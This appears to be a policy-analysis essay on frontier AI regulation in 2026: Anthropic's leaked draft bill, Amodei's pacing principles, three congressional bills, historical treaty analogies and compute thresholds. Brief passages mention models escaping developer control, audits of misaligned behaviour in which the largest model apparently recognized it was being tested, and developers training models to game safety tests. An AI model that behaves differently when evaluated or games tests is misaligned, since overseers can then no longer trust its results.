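Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's AI laws. California uses them to define the risks companies must plan for and report, but Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when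 the government can act.

The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. The botnet that Amodei described in September would do hundreds of times the required damage, but he thought it might be 6 to 12 months away. A developer could argue in court that a danger six months away is not imminent.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

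Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but it would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

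The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

### The dispute over the draft

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, based on their own June draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's version much weaker. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

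Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

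An Anthropic spokesperson defended the October draft as "sensible policies" from the framework that the company had been promoting since June. This was partly accurate, since the draft combined two restrictions that the framework had listed as alternatives, a court order for each block and a list of specified violations. The draft is harder to reconcile with the framework's position that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was strong. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other objections.

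The June order that briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models helps explain why it wanted these restrictions. The draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, which would probably have prevented such an order. Hashim also saw the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. Self-protection explains the court procedure better than the theory of raising rivals' costs does, since the procedure would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

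### Five principles for a law

Six weeks after the leak, on November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for federal legislation.

The first would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The third would require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done voluntarily.

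The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that using AI to build AI is a matter of degree, from writing routine code to designing a successor without human involvement. To stop companies from reaching that extreme, he suggests making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

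The fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favors a capability limit that would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would prefer a compute limit on AI research (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

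The table compares the principles with the October draft.

| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Procedure | Petition to a federal court | A well-defined administrative process |
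| Evaluators | Self-certified, and developers may pay them | Government agencies or organizations they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | States could go further in most areas |

Power over internal use and training is the biggest change and goes beyond all three of the developers' summer plans. Amodei also reversed the draft's approach to state laws, writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Companies that obeyed the bill would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both positions.

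However, an outline leaves room for a weaker bill. Amodei wants the administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a concern that also shaped the October draft. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe.

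### Fourteen days and six weeks

Along with the principles, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommended for legislation, though he said the company might lengthen it over time.

Anthropic had also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also recently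 paused the general release of new frontier models.

Lifland's group used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. The estimate excludes the benefit of the security work.

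The waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume that the waits apply to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

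*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new AI model, but it is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei had said in September that he wanted one or two years. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their broad agreement does not confirm that it is right.

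Some critics considered the approach inadequate. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it will also take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

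### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If officials are slow to decide, a dangerous model may reach the public under Trahan's bill, while a safe one may be delayed under Schiff's.

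The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in limiting the pace of development. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei had warned in September that a catastrophe was possible within 6 to 12 months.

It is hard to find a clear statement from any leading developer for or against a particular one of these bills. Their other statements give some idea of where they might stand:

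- Anthropic has asked for a power to block models, embedded evaluators and a speed limit, so the SAFE AI Act draft is the closest to its November principles. They differ on liability, because the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, while Amodei wants liability to depend on fault.
- OpenAI's June blueprint gave nobody the power to block a model, which conflicts with all three bills. Altman has since welcomed a federal framework, without settling whether it should include that power.
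- The compulsory tests that Google DeepMind's Hassabis eventually wants resemble the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, but his summer plan set no date for them.
- Musk's agreement with Amodei and xAI's signature on the accord leave its position on a power to block models open. Meta signed the accord too, which is no evidence that it would accept any of the bills.

Companies often say nothing about a discussion draft, and their silence reveals little. But a company that wants a speed limit now has a text it could support, oppose or try to amend. According to Mowshowitz, the bills Amodei asks for by name in his November essay are the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, which aim to restrain China rather than American developers.

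### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks and other critics suspect that the companies want rules that serve their own interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had argued, before Amodei's first pacing essay, that compulsory testing would leave models waiting in long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. He also said that frontier AI was too powerful to centralize. On September 12 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic.

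Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many rules they must follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it does not address Sacks's worry about concentration. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and the AI industry already has only a few leading firms, so a costly testing rule could matter more there.

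Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, also distrusts Amodei's plan, but his reason is that he thinks it gives government too small a role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public while advertising a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of the article, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors fails because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, and METR has no such power behind it.

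Karpf's objection was sound in September, when only the voluntary first step had definite terms. The November principles partly address it, since they would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. They do not address his point about the sale of shares. Anthropic went public in November, and its shareholders now have a direct interest in how much any limit costs.

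Anthropic has done something by Sacks's test, because it began a short waiting period and delayed a training run without a law requiring either. But these measures cost the company little, so they do not prove much. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect a large loss, though share prices move for many reasons.

The design of the rule is better evidence. A waiting period does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs well, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities and so should hold back whichever company is ahead and give the others time to catch up. Paid evaluators and risk assessments fit the theory better, since their costs are a greater burden for a smaller developer. Anthropic's support for tighter export controls still fits it best.

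Anthropic's next actions could provide more evidence about which of the two explanations is right. If it is sincere, it should keep supporting a speed limit even if it loses its lead, and should lengthen its 14-day wait even if competitors do not match it. It should also lobby as hard for the power to block its own models as it does for export controls. If it mainly wants to burden rivals, it should seek exemptions that fit its own products and lose interest in bills that would burden it more than OpenAI or Google. Its revised draft of the October bill will be useful evidence, especially if the draft includes the licensed evaluators and wider blocking power that Amodei called for in November.

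## What the earlier record predicts for limits on AI

AI developers have published plans, essays and, unintentionally, one draft bill, but Congress has not yet held a vote on a strict limit that would make them take sides. Companies in earlier industries had to do so. The table scores those companies on six conditions that might lead a company to support a limit, and its last row applies the same conditions to frontier AI developers.

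| Case | Income at stake | Substitute | Threat of harsher domestic law | Rule covers rivals | Penalty for staying out | Checks that protect secrets | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas warfare ban, 1925–26 | Almost none | Not needed | No | Yes | No | No checks | Chemists resisted |
| Nuclear safeguards, 1967–72 | Little | Not needed | No | Partly | Weak | Yes | Complained, then co-wrote |
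| CFCs, 1974–85 | Small at DuPont | Too expensive | Faded after 1980 | No | No | Not an issue | Resisted |
| CFCs, 1986–92 | About 2 percent at DuPont | Within several years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-wrote, later sought |
| Chemical weapons, 1978–97 | Almost none | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, after trials | Co-wrote |
| Bioweapons inspections, 1995–2001 | Secrets, not sales | Not needed | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Resisted visits, co-wrote the rest |
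| Kyoto, 1997–2001 | Nearly all for coal | Natural gas for some | No | Not in developing countries | No | Yes | Mostly resisted |
| HFCs, 2009–22 | One line of business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sought |
| DNA screening, 2009–26 | Cost of screening | Not needed | Weak | Yes, under a general law | No | Mostly | Sought |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Nearly all at OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing models, for a while | Yes, but uncertain | American rivals only | No | Not ready | Mixed |

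The money at stake is a better explanation of how hard companies fought than of which side they took. Coal companies had almost everything to lose and fought Kyoto hard, but the chemists of 1926 and the drug makers of the 1990s resisted limits that would barely have affected company sales. The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the companies' positions well either, since companies in five of the nine historical cases didn't need a substitute.

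A penalty for staying out best distinguishes the three treaties that won industry support (on CFCs, chemical weapons and HFCs) from the three that did not (the gas ban, the bioweapons protocol and Kyoto). Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) also calls the trade restrictions a significant incentive. But DuPont backed a cap on CFCs a year before governments agreed on the trade rules, and American chemical makers backed talks on a weapons ban in 1978, long before the treaty had a text. Penalties help explain why companies pressed the Senate to ratify, but they explain less about why companies first supported limits.

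Two conditions together fit the timing better: a company expected to keep earning money under the limit, and it expected to lose something without one. CFC makers feared an American law, chemical makers feared that others would write a treaty without them, and careful DNA suppliers were losing orders to careless ones. Drug makers met only the first condition, and most coal companies met neither. AI developers are roughly in the position of having a core product that a limit would threaten while also standing to lose something serious without one. None of the historical cases clearly combines the two. The closest case is BP and Shell in Europe, where both companies hedged.

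### How AI developers score

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to frontier models and products built on them, so they resemble coal companies more than chemical makers, which had no weapons to sell. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, so a limit on AI would threaten a smaller share of their current income. The sums at stake are growing fast. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

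The government's June order and three bills in Congress make the threat of domestic law real, but the White House opposes a slowdown. A federal law would cover American rivals but not Chinese ones. That gap already helps companies resist regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand China the lead.

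No country currently faces a penalty for refusing to limit AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties to an agreement could not shut down one another's data centers, and concludes that damage to a state's reputation would be the main deterrent to cheating. Reputational damage is a much weaker deterrent than the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

### Could existing models be the substitute?

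The comparison with coal has an obvious weakness: an AI developer that must stop training stronger models can still sell the ones it has.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a slowdown in which companies would move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, such research falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defines the research to restrict in a way that leaves companies free to serve customers and work on safety.

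If a company spending $10 billion a quarter on computing made the shift in Dean and Larsen's example, it would free up $4.6 billion (46 percent), which it could save or use to serve more customers. Its profits might even rise for a while.

Developers also have better models in reserve. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest scores 186.3 on the company's internal capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a rule stopped new training but not new releases, Anthropic could still launch a clearly better product.

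But an old model keeps its customers only until someone else offers a better one. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese companies would catch up in well under a year if they continued after American companies stopped. DuPont's substitutes sold because the treaty was taking CFCs off the market everywhere, whereas an American law would not stop Chinese developers from offering stronger models. Investors in AI companies have also paid for growth, which existing models can provide only for a time.

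A safer model might be a truer substitute if a law allowed only models that passed strict tests and one company's models passed more easily. But when Anthropic ran automated audits of four Claude models, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. If larger models are safer, a developer cannot offer customers a small, safe model in place of a large one. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and it concedes the evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most signs of recognizing it was being tested.

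Developers could therefore rely on their existing models during a short slowdown that covered all their serious competitors. Those models would be a poor substitute for new ones if the limit lasted a long time or didn't cover some of those competitors.

### What inspectors would need to see

To check whether a company obeyed a compute limit, inspectors would have to know how many chips it has, what the chips were doing, and how many operations each training run used.

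Counting chips at declared data centers is the easiest part of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes inspectors visiting data centers, matching each chip to a unique identifier, and comparing the building's power use with what the declared chips should draw, since any excess may reveal undeclared chips. Hidden sites are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, do not give off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, would therefore move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities.

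Inspectors would also need training records. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job with its chip hours, user, model and data. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check these records. Inspectors could rerun part of a training job, tap the data passing between chips, or measure power use. They could also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Methods that rely on people are available soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

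Even good accounting might miss a large training run. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could hold the error in a company's reported computing to about 6 percent under heavy pressure to cheat. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Six percent of them, or 60,000 chips, would reach 10^26 operations in about 48 days. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

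Inspections could expose AI developers' models, data and code. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the finished product, whereas a visitor to a chemical plant might learn how to improve a process. In the closest precedent, drug makers feared that an inspector might carry away an engineered microbe, and they resisted inspections. Logs of computing jobs could also reveal customers and research plans.

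Developers seem less protective of total figures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage by disclosing some of it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying much the same when he published a different measure in November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing. Companies that volunteer such totals may accept a duty to report them, but this is little evidence of whether they would let inspectors near the weights.

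### Why a fixed threshold loses force

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on AI development. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also judged that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on its own research.

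California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, a possibility that the word "most" leaves open.

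Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate for k is 0.168, and the estimated rise in b among the leading models is 0.297 a year. At that rate, the computing (F) needed to reach a given capability (C) falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

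| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for what first took 10^26 | Original equivalent of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

At this rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train when California adopted SB 53, in September 2025, would take about 10^25 by the end of 2026. The threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic requested in June would therefore temporarily restore roughly the law's original reach.

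The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure k in only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range runs from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. The threshold would never weaken if there were no gain, while a tenfold fall would take seven months at the top of the range.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One of them includes a meeting at least once a year to revise the threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold revised annually would be six times too loose just before each revision, and one revised every two months would be about 35 percent too loose. Each revision would also give companies another chance to lobby.

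Pachocki would base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training refines it. Kaplan objects that this misses gains from the later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like the open ones in the study. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit on loss as one measure among several but warns that developers could game it.

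Kaplan prefers to track what finished models can do, along with several other measures. On Anthropic's own index, its best released model scores 179.4 and OpenAI's scores 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable conditions. A limit based on that index might therefore stop Anthropic first, which would be surprising if the company were trying to raise its rivals' costs.

### Predictions by type of limit

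The predictions below apply the support condition to the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, through the end of 2027.

| Limit | Predicted stance | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Seek one national rule | Two of the three lobby to repeal state disclosure laws with no federal replacement |
| Mandatory testing | Co-write, asking for deadlines and a say in the tests | One campaigns against all compulsory tests, or two accept tests with no deadline |
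| Power to block a release | Accept in principle, then narrow the grounds | Two endorse a bill that requires approval before every frontier release |
| Waiting period | Accept a short one that covers all American rivals | All three oppose any wait, or one waits 60 days or more for a year while its rivals do not |
| Compute limit | Resist a cap low enough to stop their next training run | One endorses such a cap |
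| Halt | Resist, unless China verifiably halts too | One backs a halt that binds only American companies |

Disclosure adds little burden for these companies because they already publish much of what the laws require. Testing is a greater burden, but it falls most lightly on companies that already have large safety teams, so the argument will mostly be about who designs the tests and how long testers may take. If officials can block releases, however, a company could lose a product it has already paid to train. Chemical makers accepted inspectors and then tried to influence what the inspectors could see. AI developers will probably accept a power to block releases and then try to influence when officials can use it.

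The waiting period is the hardest to predict, because Anthropic proposed one while it was ahead. A company with purely commercial motives would probably not have done that, unless it expected so short a wait to harm its business very little.

How efficiently a company trains its models should affect its view of a compute limit. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a cap at 10^26 operations would hurt Anthropic less than its competitors, and the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that Anthropic would ask for one. Instead, Anthropic asked for a lower reporting threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most other developers.

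A halt would end the growth that investors have paid for. But if it also stopped Chinese companies, every developer would keep its current products and spend much less on research, and some executives might find that tolerable.

### Companies that would take a different view

Developers behind the leaders have more reason to resist testing, because they would pay similar costs out of smaller sales. They should welcome a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models, since it would help them catch up. This prediction would be wrong if a trailing developer campaigned against a wait that applied only to models stronger than its own. Their views on a compute limit should depend on how many chips they own. xAI had trained two of the three models above 10^26 floating-point operations on Epoch AI's list in May, so a limit would remove an advantage it has over smaller companies such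 as Mistral.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so officials who want to block a dangerous one have to act before release. These developers will therefore probably accept disclosure but resist compulsory approval more strongly than companies that can withdraw a model later. This prediction would be wrong if a major open-weight developer endorsed compulsory approval without an exemption for downloadable models.

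Chip makers are likely to stay out of disputes over disclosure and testing rules but fight a compute limit or a halt. They may be open to a bargain on verification. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of these restrictions and increase revenue. Nvidia now opposes compulsory location checks, but it will probably accept them if the same law lets it sell to more countries. If Nvidia turns down such an offer, this prediction is wrong.

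The prediction for Chinese developers is the least certain, because their government would probably decide for them. According to Baker and colleagues, the government has backed away from stricter safety proposals, amid discussion in which some called failure to develop the greatest threat to security. A global cap set near the level of the most advanced American systems would stop American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up, so Chinese companies have some reason to favor the cap while objecting to foreign inspectors. This prediction would be wrong if a Chinese developer asked for foreign inspections without also asking for relief from chip export controls.

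### What published comparisons conclude about industry

Researchers who compare AI with earlier treaties have paid more attention to states than to companies. In the five lessons they drew from their case studies, Wasil and colleagues treat industry mainly as an owner of information that inspections might expose. They expect governments to allow more transparency when the danger seems greater. The history of the bioweapons protocol gives some reason to doubt this, because governments that took germ weapons seriously still refused inspections.

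*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* treats the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because the treaty regulates materials and plants that also have civilian uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* reports that critics of proposals for an AI version of the IAEA often object that private companies have a much larger role in AI than in nuclear technology. The two comparisons suggest that the chemical treaty, whose inspectors visit thousands of private plants, is the better guide to dealing with companies.

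The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence cites the American laws that followed the chemical weapons and ozone treaties as evidence that governments can bind their own industries. Governments can do this, but a legislature may also weaken a treaty when it passes the law to implement it, as Congress did with the chemical weapons treaty.

Finke makes the most direct prediction about companies: those with money at stake will work hard to meet any conditions an agreement sets for loosening its limits, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. If a cap rose once models passed a safety test, for example, developers would have a strong reason to train models for that particular test. None of the eight agreements Finke reviewed, which include the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions for ending it entirely, so earlier industries offer little guidance here.

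### How far the inference can be trusted

With only six treaty fights, a condition could match industry support by chance. The penalty for staying out was present in exactly the three treaties that industry supported, but a condition present in three of the six at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. Someone who tried six such independent conditions would have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

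The six cases are also famous. If companies persuade governments to drop a proposed limit before anyone drafts a treaty, historians have much less to study. The record therefore probably overstates how often an industry comes to accept a limit.

Governments' interests are hard to separate from companies' in nearly every case, including the failures of the bioweapons protocol and the Kyoto Protocol. Even someone who correctly predicts what AI developers will ask for may predict the law poorly, especially as armies and intelligence agencies come to depend on the developers' models.

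The biggest difference from the past is that some people who run AI companies were worried about the technology's risks early on. DuPont had sold CFCs for more than forty years before anyone suspected them of harming ozone. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Many employees are worried too. More than a thousand AI workers have asked for the means to slow their own industry, whereas American chemists lobbied against the gas ban in 1926. AI workers can also put pressure on an employer by leaving.

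Such fears could lead a company to support stricter limits than its profits would justify, as Anthropic's proposed waiting period may show. But they can also give it a reason to stay ahead. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to move its competitors toward safer practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A founder who believes this and a founder who cares only about profit would both oppose a halt that binds only their own company.
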